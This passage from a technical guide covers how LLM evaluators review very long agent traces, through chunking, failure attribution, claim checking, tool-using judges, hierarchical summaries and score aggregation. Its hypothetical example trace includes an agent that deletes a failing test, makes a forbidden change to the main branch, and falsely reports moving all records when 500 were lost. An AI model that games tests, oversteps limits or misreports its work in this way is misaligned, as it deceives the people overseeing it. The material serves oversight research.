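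Teams can also limit each call to one criterion and one chunk. Applying ten criteria to each of 40 chunks takes 400 calls and about six million tokens of trace input. However, a criterion that requires something to be present, such as a test run, would fail most chunks even when the full trace meets it. Each call should instead report any test runs it finds and where they are, and a later step that has all 40 reports should make the verdict.

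### Translation errors at three lengths

The clearest evidence that smaller scopes help comes from translation. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) gave evaluators the same translations in pieces of three sizes: segments of one or a few sentences (103 tokens on average, including the source text), whole documents (507 tokens), and random groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). The translations were from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese, and people had already marked the errors in them.

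The evaluator had to list each error with its type and severity. Software then turned the lists into scores and ranked the translation systems. Ranking accuracy is the share of system pairs that the evaluator puts in the same order as the human annotators.

All six models reported fewer errors when given the same text in longer pieces. Average ranking accuracy also fell for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. None of these inputs came close to filling a context window, so truncation cannot explain the declines.

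Domhan and Zhu suspect that the length of the answer is part of the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error lists averaged about 300 tokens when it reviewed whole documents, but the combined lists came to about 1,000 tokens when it reviewed the same documents segment by segment. In a large collection of ordinary chats with language models, 99% of responses were shorter than 516 tokens, so a complete list of errors is an unusually long answer for a model. An evaluator can therefore stop listing errors long before it reaches its output limit, and the stop reason will look normal.

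One of the three remedies tested gave the model five worked examples about as long as the text under review, instead of the usual three short ones. This barely raised the number of errors the model reported, and ranking accuracy still dropped on long inputs.

Focus Sentence Prompting worked much better. Each call contains the full source and translation but asks the model to evaluate only one sentence. The model can still use the rest of the document, for example to check what a pronoun refers to. The table compares this method with a prompt that asks for all errors at once, for the two models whose running times Domhan and Zhu report. The error counts are estimates from multiplying those times by the number of errors reported per second.

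| Model and method | Accuracy, documents | Accuracy, groups of five | Errors reported, documents | Errors reported, groups of five | Time, groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, all at once | 72.1% | 72.6% | 64,000 | 23,000 | 13 min |
| Qwen2.5-32B, one sentence | 80.6% | 82.3% | 120,000 | 116,000 | 58 min |
| DeepSeek-V3, all at once | 82.0% | 72.6% | 73,000 | 37,000 | 46 min |
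| DeepSeek-V3, one sentence | 85.0% | 86.6% | 148,000 | 142,000 | 156 min |

When the models had to find all the errors at once, grouping the documents in fives cut the number of errors reported by about 64% for Qwen and 50% for DeepSeek. When each call checked one sentence, the number fell by only 3% to 4%. These narrower calls took 3.4 to 4.5 times as long on the groups of five, mostly because the models wrote more. Servers can reduce the computation needed to repeat the document in every call by storing and reusing the shared part of the prompt.

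Evaluators reported more errors under Focus Sentence Prompting, and on long inputs those errors overlapped better with the ones people had marked, so at least some of the additional errors were real rather than false alarms.

Domhan and Zhu's remaining remedy was to train GPT-4o further on 43,307 human-annotated examples at all three lengths. Its error counts became much more even across lengths and its ranking accuracy stayed high, including for translation directions not in the training data. The trained model ranked the systems well even though it reported fewer errors than the other methods on segments and single documents, so a longer list of errors is not necessarily better. Training only has to be done once, but it requires labelled examples, which most teams that review agent traces do not have.

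Checking a translation one sentence at a time misses any source sentence that the translator left out entirely, because the method goes through the sentences of the translation. For this reason, Domhan and Zhu recommend the trained model where one is available. Another option is to match source and translation sentence by sentence before scoring, as Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) do in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents*. A source sentence without a match is then a likely omission.

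The study's design also somewhat favours small scopes. The five documents in a group were unrelated, so seeing them together did not help a reviewer, and the study did not specifically test for errors that run through a document, such as a name translated in two ways. In an agent trace, those errors may be the serious ones.

### Which agent failed, and at which step

For traces, the best scope depends on the question. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed runs by multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

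GPT-4o then reviewed the logs in three ways:

- In whole-trace review, it read the complete log in one call and named an agent and a step.
- In step-by-step review, it received the log one step at a time, and the review ended at the first step it judged to be a mistake.
- In binary search, it chose the half of the log that contained the mistake, then received only that half, and repeated this until a single step remained.

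The table shows results for the 58 logs from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents. The evaluator did not have the correct answers to the tasks. The token counts come from a cost comparison on the same logs.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0% | 4.2% | – |
| Whole trace | 53.4% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.8% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
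| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

To decide which agent was at fault, the evaluator has to compare what several agents did, and whole-trace review shows it all of their actions together. Step-by-step review can stop at a small early error before the evaluator sees the serious one. To identify the exact step, the evaluator has to examine individual actions closely, which is easier when it judges them one at a time. If an answer within five steps of the mistake counts as correct, whole-trace review is again the most accurate of the three methods, at 43.1% compared with 33.6% for step-by-step review.

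The difference in step accuracy is small, since 8.8% is about five correct answers and 3.5% is about two. A further 126 logs came from automatically generated systems and had at most 10 steps. On these, when the methods were not given the task's correct answer, all of them were worse at identifying the step than random choice, which scored 19.1%. The ranking of the methods is better supported than any single figure, because it was broadly the same for several other models.

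All three methods got worse as logs grew longer, and for logs of 93 to 130 steps they hardly ever named the right step. Step-by-step review declined most, perhaps because it stops at the first step the evaluator flags. If the evaluator wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and the decisive mistake is at step 50, it reaches that step in only 8% of reviews (0.95^49). Reviewing every step and then choosing among the flagged ones avoids this problem but takes more calls.

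Binary search fails if any one choice is wrong, because that choice discards the half of the log that contains the mistake. A log of 128 steps takes seven choices, so if each is correct 80% of the time, the search ends at the right step in 21% of cases. The first call also has to read the entire log, so binary search does not help when the log exceeds the context window.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also combined two of the methods, using a whole-trace call to identify the agent and then reviewing only that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy to 12.3%, from 7.9% for step-by-step review alone in the same comparison, but used 149,177 tokens.

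*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on the same Magentic-One logs. Reviewing step by step, it named the correct step in 25.9% of the logs, nearly three times GPT-4o's best step accuracy. It named the correct agent in 58.6%, which is higher than GPT-4o's agent accuracy with the whole trace. A whole-trace result for Opus 5 would show whether the trade-off between step accuracy and agent accuracy persists.

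Giving the evaluator a better representation of the trace also helps, but more on some logs than others. When Opus 5 worked from a graph of influences within the run, it named the correct step in 55.2% of the shorter logs, compared with 42.4% for step-by-step review. On the 58 Magentic-One logs it reached 29.3%, only about two more logs than step-by-step review. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) introduced a method called CHIEF, which had the same step accuracy on those logs and named the correct agent more often, in 72.4% of them.

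Who&When Pro, a much larger and more recent benchmark, contains 12,326 failed traces, according to *ReCast* (2026). Its creators took successful runs, inserted one controlled error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. Because each error was planted and has a proven effect on the outcome, the label does not depend on an expert's opinion. Evaluators must not receive the notes that record where the error is, and *BLADE* (2026) removes such notes before testing.

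Expert labels are open to dispute. The three annotators of the original logs were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption that each failure has one decisive step and collects several annotators' views with their reasons. An evaluator that names a different step from the labeled one may therefore have found another real cause.

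In these benchmarks, the evaluator is also told that something went wrong, a limitation that *CatchBench* (2026) points out in Who&When Pro. In an ordinary review, the run may be fine. A method that always assigns blame would do well on failed traces but would be wrong on every successful one.

### One claim and its evidence

For reports and other factual texts, the scope can be a single claim. FActScore (2023) popularized this approach. A language model splits a text, such as a biography, into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. For each fact, software retrieves passages from a trusted source such as Wikipedia, and a model decides whether they support it. The score is the percentage of facts that are supported, so a text with 17 out of 20 scores 85%.

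Splitting a text into separate claims can change the meaning. "She won the prize in 1911, her second" contains two facts, but an evaluator can't check "It was her second" alone. The splitting step has to replace "it" and "her" with names, and a wrong name leaves the evaluator checking a claim that isn't in the text.

On long documents, checking each claim separately can use many times more tokens than reading the text once. Suppose a 100-page report of 40,000 tokens contains 2,000 claims, and each check needs 1,000 tokens of instructions and evidence. The checks would use two million tokens, 50 times the length of the report. If the search finds the right passage for 95% of the claims, the evaluator has to judge the other 100 without it, and may well mark true claims as unsupported. Several rounds of search, as in Judge-R1, could recover some of the missing passages.

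This method does not depend on where a claim appears in the document. But it checks only what the text says, so a safety report that omits a failed test could get a perfect score.

### Evaluators that choose what to read

An evaluator with tools can start with only the task and a list of the available material. It then searches, opens files and runs checks until it has enough evidence for a verdict.

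In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 55 software tasks with 365 separate requirements, such as saving images at a certain resolution in a certain folder. Three coding agents attempted the tasks. Three human experts judged whether the results met each requirement, then debated until they agreed. The tool-using evaluator agreed with their consensus about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for an ordinary LLM evaluator. It also took about 98% less time and money than the experts.

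These agreement rates overstate how well the evaluators judged, because the agents failed most of the requirements. An evaluator that always answered "not met" would have agreed with the experts on about 63% of the verdicts, or 79% if a requirement counts as met only when its prerequisites are too. The tool-using evaluator was clearly better than a constant answer, but the ordinary one may have been little better. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), which used newer material, tool-using evaluators also consistently did better than ordinary ones on 516 traces from 155 tasks.

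With tools, an evaluator can also find evidence that the trace does not contain. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) describe an agent that sends a document to the group the user named. The trace looks routine, and only the membership list shows that one member is outside the company. In their browser tests, an evaluator that read the trace caught 5 of 22 harmful outcomes, and one that inspected the resulting state caught 21. Splitting the trace into chunks would not have closed that gap.

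*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method in which a model reads a very long prompt by writing code. The software stores the prompt as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening characters. The model writes code to search or divide the text, and that code can call another model on each slice. The results stay in variables, so they do not fill the main model's context window. The main model repeats this until it sets a final answer.

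The table shows scores for GPT-5 alone and in this arrangement, where GPT-5-mini handled the slices. OOLONG requires labeling nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing entries with each other. The questions in BrowseComp-Plus cover 1,000 documents, and those in CodeQA cover a codebase.

| Task | Input tokens | GPT-5 alone | With code only | With code and calls on slices |
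|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6–11 million | 0.0 (too long) | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| CodeQA | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 (some too long) | 58.0 | 62.0 |

When the answer is in a few documents, most of the gain comes from keeping the text outside the prompt and searching it with code. Calling a model on slices of the text matters more when the answer depends on every entry. On OOLONG, code alone did worse than GPT-5 reading the list directly. The OOLONG-Pairs result is the most relevant to reviews, since finding a contradiction also means comparing entries, but none of the four tasks requires the model to find unspecified defects.

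The average cost on BrowseComp-Plus was $0.99 per question. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab estimate that reading the whole input with GPT-5-mini would have cost $1.50 to $2.75, so a typical run must have left much of the text unread by any model. They observed the model using what it already knew to narrow the search. This is efficient when a question has one answer, because the model can stop once it has found it. A reviewer looking for defects can't tell when it has found them all, and if it searches only where defects seem likely, it will miss any that are elsewhere.

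Setia and colleagues provide the nearest evidence that tool-using evaluators stop early. They compared an evaluator that could only inspect the final state with one that also received the trace. Over 150 episodes, the evaluator with the trace averaged 12.6 tool calls, of which 7.4 gathered evidence, while the one without it averaged 24.1, of which 18.5 gathered evidence. The evaluator with the trace also missed more harmful outcomes. It may have checked less because the trace seemed to settle the matter. The inputs were modest in size and the study did not vary their length, so the rate of early stopping on a 600,000-token trace is unknown.

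A record of tool calls at least exposes this kind of loss by showing which parts the evaluator opened. A team can also require the evaluator to open every part before returning a pass, although that gives up most of the saving from opening only some parts.

### A contradiction between chunks 3 and 31

When the example trace is divided into 40 chunks, chunk 3 covers tokens 30,001 to 45,000 and chunk 31 covers tokens 450,001 to 465,000. Suppose a tool result in chunk 3 shows that the old database holds 12,400 customer records, and in chunk 31 the agent reports that it has moved all 11,900 records to the new one. The agent has lost 500 records, and nothing else in the trace mentions either number.

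No call that receives a single chunk can detect this contradiction. Chunk 3 would read the same in a sound run where both numbers were 12,400, and chunk 31 would read the same in a sound run where both were 11,900, so every chunk of the faulty trace could come from a sound one. A better model would not help, and if the 40 calls return only a pass or fail, no rule for combining their results can reveal the contradiction.

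Shared context means giving every call some of the same text, usually the user's request. A request of 2,000 tokens adds 80,000 tokens over 40 calls, equal to about 13% of the trace. Sharing the request would expose another defect in the example, the forbidden change to the main branch at token 470,000, because the call on chunk 32 would include the user's ban. It would not expose the missing records unless someone already knew that the count in chunk 3 mattered.

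Overlap repeats the end of one chunk at the start of the next. The agent deletes a failing test at token 300,000, where chunk 20 ends, so without overlap the command and its result could fall in different chunks. Repeating 1,000 tokens at each of the 39 boundaries keeps them together and adds 39,000 tokens in total. But no practical overlap could span the 405,000 tokens between chunks 3 and 31.

A cross-reference pass can find the missing records. Each call lists the defects in its chunk and notes any facts that another part could contradict, such as counts, permissions and promises, with their positions. At 500 tokens per chunk, the notes come to 20,000 tokens, which one more call can compare. The instructions should name the kinds of fact to record, because nothing in chunk 3 shows that 12,400 is important. If the call leaves it out, the later comparison fails.

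More exhaustive methods avoid this dependence on notes but use far more tokens. Comparing every pair of chunks takes 780 calls and 23.4 million tokens. Another method applies the idea behind Focus Sentence Prompting by including the whole trace in every call and focusing on one chunk at a time. This takes 40 calls and 24 million tokens before any savings from prompt caching. It also needs a context window of more than 600,000 tokens, and the model may still miss the distant passage.

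Whichever method finds the two numbers, the evaluator should check the original passages before it reports a defect, and search for anything that happened to the records in between. In another trace, the agent might have removed 500 duplicate records in chunk 17, which would make the difference correct, but a call that received only chunks 3 and 31 would still report an error.

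## Hierarchical summaries as input to the evaluator

A call that receives one chunk of a trace has no overview of the run. Hierarchical evaluation provides one by having a model summarise the parts first, so that a later call can judge the whole run from the summaries. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Split the material into chunks, at natural boundaries where possible.
2. Have a model summarise each chunk. Its prompt includes the review criteria, and the summary gives the position of every fact that bears on them.
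3. If the summaries are too long for one call, have a model merge neighbouring ones into shorter summaries. Repeat this until they fit.
4. Have the evaluator judge the remaining summaries and list suspected defects.
5. Return to the original text for each suspected defect, and confirm or reject it there.

The 600,000-token example trace has 40 chunks. At 750 tokens each, their summaries total 30,000 tokens and fit in one call without merging. A six-million-token trace has 400 such chunks and 300,000 tokens of summaries, too many for a call with room for 180,000. Merging the summaries in groups of ten reduces them to 40 summaries totaling 30,000 tokens, but each summary token then covers 200 tokens of the trace instead of 20.

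This merging forms a tree, with the chunks at the bottom and the final summaries at the top. The main alternative is a running summary. The model summarises the first chunk, then updates that summary as it reads each later chunk. If the summary grows too long, the model compresses it.

A running summary gives the model some information about earlier chunks as it reads each new one. If the user's ban from chunk 1 is still in the summary, the model can recognise a violation when the agent changes the main branch in chunk 32. But the 40 calls have to run one after another, and early details pass through many updates. If each update has a 98% chance of keeping a detail, a detail from the first chunk has only a 45% chance of surviving all 39 later updates.

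### A method for checking work too long to read

The tree method comes from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words, although the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. They included earlier summaries from the same level in each prompt to give later passages some context.

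Wu and colleagues were mainly interested in how people can supervise a model whose work takes too long to check. Someone who rates a summary of a whole novel has to read the novel first, and the researchers estimated that collecting training data this way would cost over 50 times as much per example. With the tree, a person only had to compare each summary with its direct input, either a short passage or a set of lower-level summaries. Anyone who doubted a statement in the final summary could also trace it down the tree to the original text, as in step 5 above.

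They tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020, which the raters had read in full. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and more than 15% scored 5, but their average score was well below that of human summaries. Ratings for whole books were lower than those for any single step because errors from every level accumulated.

Checking one step at a time can't reveal this accumulation. If a chunk summary leaves out an important event, a rater who sees only the chunk summaries may still give the merged summary full marks. An automated check that compares each summary only with the text it was made from has the same weakness.

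Each additional level of summarizing also loses some information. Wu and colleagues had another model answer questions about books and film scripts using only the summaries. Its answers matched the reference answers better with the summaries from one level below the top (21.0 on ROUGE-L) than with the final summary (18.5).

A team should therefore stop merging as soon as the summaries fit. In the example, the final call has room for 4,500 tokens per chunk instead of 750. Longer summaries would keep more detail, but the evaluator would have to read up to 180,000 tokens and could overlook some of them.

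### What summaries lose

A summariser may drop a detail because it looks minor. An (2026), in *Fidelity Before Structure*, gives the example of a user who tells a coding assistant, "Please use type hints everywhere." A summary might record only a preference for type hints and lose the word "everywhere". In a test with constructed conversations, a system that relied on summaries reproduced such facts exactly in 14% of cases, compared with 91% for one that retrieved the original wording. An evaluator with only the summary could not tell that a single function without type hints breaks the instruction.

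Summaries can also omit details that matter only in combination. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which resentment builds through many small incidents, each too minor for a chapter summary. Similarly, 30 ignored warnings in a trace could together be the most serious finding of the review, even though each one alone may not deserve space in a 750-token summary.

A summary can add a connection that is not in the source. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model in the 2021 study saw too little of the chapter to know this and summarised the request as a marriage proposal. Similarly, a model that sees a deleted test next to a comment about old code might write that the agent "removed an outdated test", which gives the deletion a justification that isn't in the trace.

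Summaries can also hide contradictions. In the example trace, the conflicting record counts in chunks 3 and 31 could both disappear. One chunk might be summarized as "the agent counted the records" and the other as "the agent moved all the records", and the merged summary would then describe a successful migration.

Once a level omits a detail, the levels above cannot restore it. Suppose each level keeps a given detail with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Three levels then keep it with probability 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Detecting the missing records requires two details, and both survive three levels with probability only 0.53. In practice, a prominent event may survive every level while a passing remark disappears at the first, so the average is a poor guide to whether the evidence of a particular defect will survive.

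A length limit on the summary can cause similar losses without any warning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested running summaries on a task where an agent adds up numbers from a chain of files. With a limit of about 400 words, which they describe as their own silent truncation, the agent failed all three runs with 30 files and all three with 60. Without the limit, it succeeded in three of five runs with 30 files and four of five with 60, but only three of ten with 120.

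In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared errors in the two kinds of summary. GPT-4 summarised 100 recent books, which averaged 190,000 tokens, once by tree merging and once with a running summary. Four annotators marked anything confusing in the summaries. They marked 840 errors in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones.

| Error | What the annotators found | Running summary, per 100 sentences | Tree merging, per 100 sentences |
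|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, place or object without enough explanation | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event without key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A missing reason or motive | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | A sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The same information twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail irrelevant to the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
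| Inconsistency | A contradiction | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | A grammatical error or ambiguous wording | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Omissions were the most common errors with both methods. Tree merging produced fewer errors of every type except inconsistency, where the difference was very small. Chang and colleagues attribute its overall advantage to its simpler instructions, since a model that updates a summary has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise the rest.

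The table understates what the summaries lost, because the annotators did not read the books. They could mark an omission only if the summary mentioned something without explaining it, so they could not notice when a whole subplot was missing.

A summary with fewer errors of this kind isn't necessarily better for an evaluator. When annotators compared the two versions, they preferred the running summary's level of detail in 83% of cases and the merged summary's in 11%, but they more often preferred the merged version for structure and logical consistency. A person may reasonably choose a summary that reads well, but an evaluator needs evidence, even in disjointed text.

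Larger chunks improved running summaries but not tree merging. With Claude 2, the share of sentences without errors in running summaries rose from 78.6% to 90.9% when the chunks grew from 2,048 to 88,000 tokens, presumably because the model had to update the summary far less often. However, Claude 2's summaries from large chunks tended to leave out information from the beginning or middle of a book, and one omitted the entire first generation of a family saga.

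The last step of the procedure, returning to the source, corrects only some of these losses. If a summary omits the proof that a requirement was met, the evaluator may report a violation, but checking the original text will correct the error. Im's verifier had no such step, so it rejected valid requests when shortened conversations left out an order's status and a customer's authentication. If a summary omits the violation itself, the evaluator has nothing to flag and no reason to open the original passage.

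A tester can find out where that happens by searching the summaries at each level for planted defects. If a defect is missing from the first summary, the prompt for summarising chunks needs work. If it reaches the final summaries and the evaluator still doesn't report it, better summaries won't help.

### Knowing in advance what to keep

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's results on 12 real agent traces are among the most favourable for condensed input. Their software reduced each trace to a compiled view, a short text including the user's goal, the latest activity, the files touched and running totals. Models then answered factual questions about the run, such as how many turns it had, which tool the agent used most and what the last error was.

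In a full rerun of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.86 out of 1 with the compiled view and 0.51 with the raw tail, the last 100,000 characters of the trace. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.78 to 0.93 and 0.42 to 0.61, do not overlap. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.81 and 0.46. For Sonnet, the view used roughly 5,000 tokens per trace, compared with about 65,000 for the tail.

Because the raw tail leaves out almost all of the run, Pakhomov and Nijkamp added a flat log, a condensed record of the whole run with the same 100,000-character limit. In the original experiment, Sonnet scored 0.25 lower with this log than with the view, and Haiku scored 0.33 lower. On the question about which files the agent had touched, the flat log raised Sonnet's score from 0.13 to 0.71, but the view raised it to 1.0. Covering the whole run therefore explains only part of the view's advantage.

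The researchers did not compare the view with the full input, because no model available to them could take in a median-sized trace in one call. A model with search tools could have explored the whole trace over several calls, but they left that test for later work. The results therefore show only that the view was better than two shortened versions of the trace.

The questions also favoured the view. Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed them together with its fields, and their software could have answered nearly all of them correctly without a model. A program wrote the view by extracting facts with fixed rules, so the test provides little evidence about what model-written summaries omit or invent. The test measured question answering, and none of the questions were about whether the agent had done anything wrong.

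An's experiments also test question answering, using systems that stored information from long conversations before receiving the questions. One system stored verbatim chunks, and another stored notes that a model had extracted, such as decisions, reminders and key facts. For each question, both retrieved the most relevant items and passed them to GPT-4o.

Verbatim chunks did better than notes on both main benchmarks. On LoCoMo, whose conversations average about 26,000 tokens, the system with chunks answered 43.9% of 699 questions correctly, compared with 28.0% for the system with notes. On LongMemEval-S, with about 115,000 tokens of history per question, the scores were 67.4% and 45.4%. A rolling summary scored 5.7% on LoCoMo, and keeping only the last five turns scored 5.0%.

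Notes are shorter than chunks, so their size could have caused the difference. To test this, An stored single sentences in their original wording. In those runs, unit size explained 6.6 points of a 16.3-point gap, and An attributes most of the rest to lost detail. Randomly deleting tokens from the chunks also lowered accuracy steadily, from 43.9% with the full text to 9.0% with a fifth of it.

But notes did better when the facts matched the categories the model had been told to record. When questions about constructed conversations combined several such facts, the pass rate was 81% for the system with notes and about 25% for the system with chunks. As with the compiled view, a condensed version works well if its designer knows what the reader will need.

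A review often falls between these cases. If a criterion forbids deleting tests, the prompt for each chunk can require the summary to list every deletion, with the file name and the agent's stated reason. But if the instruction is to find any serious problem, the summariser has to predict what will matter. Verbatim retrieval is not an obvious solution either, because the search needs a query to select passages. One source lists review based on summaries among the uses that remain untested.

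### Attaching source passages to the summaries

Summaries can supplement the original text instead of replacing it. When An stored the extracted notes alongside the verbatim chunks, accuracy on LoCoMo was 42.5%, not significantly different from the 43.9% with chunks alone. Replacing the chunks with the notes lowered accuracy by almost 16 points.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, applied a similar idea to tree merging. They used 194 novels averaging 133,000 tokens and 151 US court cases averaging 156,000. For each chunk, their software selected passages from the original, for example by extracting key sentences. The model then merged either the summaries, with these passages as supporting evidence, or the passages alone.

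They scored each summary by comparing its facts with those in an expert's summary. For novels summarised by Llama 3.1 70B, ordinary merging scored 42.2. Adding extracted sentences raised the score to 45.6, but using only the extracted sentences scored 23.5. The extracted text tended to cover single events at length, including casual dialogue and scene descriptions, which left less room for the rest of the plot.

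Ou and Lapata also manually checked the claims in the summaries of one novel. With ordinary merging, 59.1% of the claims were correct, compared with 72.7% when the model also had the extracted sentences. This is weak evidence, because the percentages would fit summaries of only 22 claims each, which would make the difference three claims.

The same manual check shows a risk in relying on automatic tests of summaries. Two metrics that measure whether the source supports a summary gave higher average scores to merging extracted sentences alone than to using them alongside summaries, but the manual check found that only 48.8% of the claims from the sentences-only version were correct. Such metrics also don't measure whether a summary covers the important events, so a high-scoring summary can still omit what a reviewer needs.

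In the example trace, attaching a 750-token excerpt to each summary would double the input of the final call to 60,000 tokens, which still fits easily. The excerpts help most if they contain the exact wording of instructions, permissions and results, but they cannot help with a passage the software did not select.

### Summaries compared with the full text

When a document fits in one call, researchers can measure directly how much summarising it first reduces the quality of the output. *CourtPressGER* (Nagl, Elganayni et al., 2025) makes this comparison using decisions from Germany's highest courts, which average about 10,800 tokens. Models wrote press releases from either the full decision or a hierarchical summary of it, so the task tests summarising rather than review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the releases from 1 to 10, and three people ranked a small sample of them from 1 (best) to 11.

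| Model | Score from summaries | Score from full text | Average human rank from summaries | Average human rank from full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.84 | 7.98 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.08 | 7.70 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.01 | 6.33 | 6.9 | 5.4 |

All three models scored higher with the full text than with summaries. The difference was very small for GPT-4o and largest for Mistral 7B, the smallest model. Nagl and colleagues conclude that smaller models need hierarchical summaries for long judgments. That is true when a judgment exceeds the model's context window, but the results in the table don't support summarising one that fits. The human rankings agree with the scores, though they cover only 14 cases.

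The size of the loss may not carry over to longer material. The software adjusted the chunk size to suit each model, so GPT-4o may have needed less merging than Mistral. A press release also presents the main points of a decision, which a summary is most likely to keep. A reviewer looking for one faulty step in the court's reasoning would need details that a press release can omit.

For novels, giving evaluators the full text was not clearly better than giving them summaries. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) is the most direct test of review. Its evaluators critiqued and scored 150 recent books from a collection averaging 121,000 tokens per book. Yang and Jin then compared the scores with average reader ratings on Goodreads.

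They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which compares the order of every pair of books. In the table, 0 means no relation and 100 means identical rankings.

| What the evaluator received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole book in one call (shorter books only) | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| One chapter at a time, updating its verdict | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| A summary of the book with excerpts | 13.4 | 14.4 |
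| One chapter at a time, with the scores averaged | 15.2 | 15.1 |

Summaries gave better results than whole books, but the two rows are not strictly comparable because the one-call test covered only books that fit in a 128,000-token window. Agreement with readers was weak for every method. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 13.4 means that GPT-4o put about 57% of the pairs in the same order as the readers, compared with 50% for guessing.

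Updating a verdict chapter by chapter did worse than judging a finished summary. Yang and Jin suggest this is because the model has to understand a new chapter while revising its earlier opinion, and because inconsistencies accumulate over many updates. A team that uses a running summary for a trace may therefore do better to record only facts along the way and ask for a verdict at the end.

Summaries were less useful for judging qualities of the text itself. GPT-4o's scores for writing correlated at 10.2 with the overall reader ratings when it read every chapter, but only at 4.5 when it worked from the summary and excerpts. DeepSeek's correlation fell from 7.0 to 1.8. For plot and characters, GPT-4o did slightly better with summaries.

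The summaries also contained more useful information than these evaluators used. Yang and Jin trained an eight-billion-parameter model, NovelCritique, on readers' reviews. Given summaries and excerpts, it reached a correlation of 27.7, about twice GPT-4o's. Some of the gain may come from learning which genres and premises readers tend to rate highly, since the model also received genres and premises as input.

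None of this measures how well an evaluator finds a particular defect. A summary can convey many of the general qualities that determine a novel's average rating without any single sentence being essential, but one line in a trace may decide whether the run passes.

Summaries make repeated evaluation cheaper. GPT-4o's scores varied between runs on long inputs, so Yang and Jin averaged five runs. The software reads the book once to summarise it, then reuses the summary for each run. Replacing GPT-4o with the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the summariser caused no significant decline. But all five evaluations depend on the same summary, so averaging them cannot recover anything the summary left out.

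## Combining partial verdicts, and when dividing the input helps

After 40 calls have each reviewed one chunk of the 600,000-token example trace, an aggregator must combine their results into one verdict. The aggregator can be a fixed rule or another model call. Different aggregators can produce opposite verdicts from the same 40 results.

### Averages, minimums and products

Suppose an evaluator scores a trace in 40 chunks. It gives 39 of them 9 out of 10, and it gives 1 to the chunk in which the agent deletes a customer database. The average is 8.8, which most teams would accept. The table compares this trace with two mediocre but harmless ones. The geometric mean of 40 scores is the 40th root of their product. For the last row, each score is divided by 10 and treated as a probability.

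| Rule | 39 chunks at 9, one at 1 | 40 chunks at 8 | 4 chunks at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Geometric mean | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Minimum | 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Product | 0.0016 | 0.00013 | 0.41 |

Only the minimum ranks the trace with the deleted database last. The product also depends heavily on length, and is about 3,000 times lower for 40 chunks than for four of the same quality.

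Most evidence on these rules comes from process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning so that software can pick the best of several answers. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) tested how often that choice changes when a step is missing from a chain. In all 14 combinations of scoring model and benchmark, the choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean. This does not establish that a more stable rule picks more correct answers.

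Taking the minimum score suits errors that invalidate everything after them. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024), it was far better than averaging for judging whether steps were valid. Averaging was slightly better for judging whether steps were redundant, possibly because those scores were noisier. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found averaging slightly better, but kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

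Noise lowers the minimum score as the number of chunks grows. If scores for sound chunks vary around 9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest of four is about 8.5 on average, the lowest of 40 about 7.9, and the lowest of 400 about 7.5. A pass mark of 8 chosen using short traces would therefore fail many long traces that have nothing wrong with them.

The right rule also depends on what each score means. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes scores for whether a step is correct from estimates of whether the whole attempt will succeed. The minimum and the product suit scores for correctness, but the last score worked better for estimates of success because it already takes the earlier steps into account. Similarly, if each call rates whether an agent is on course to finish its task, an average penalises a run that went wrong early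 and recovered.

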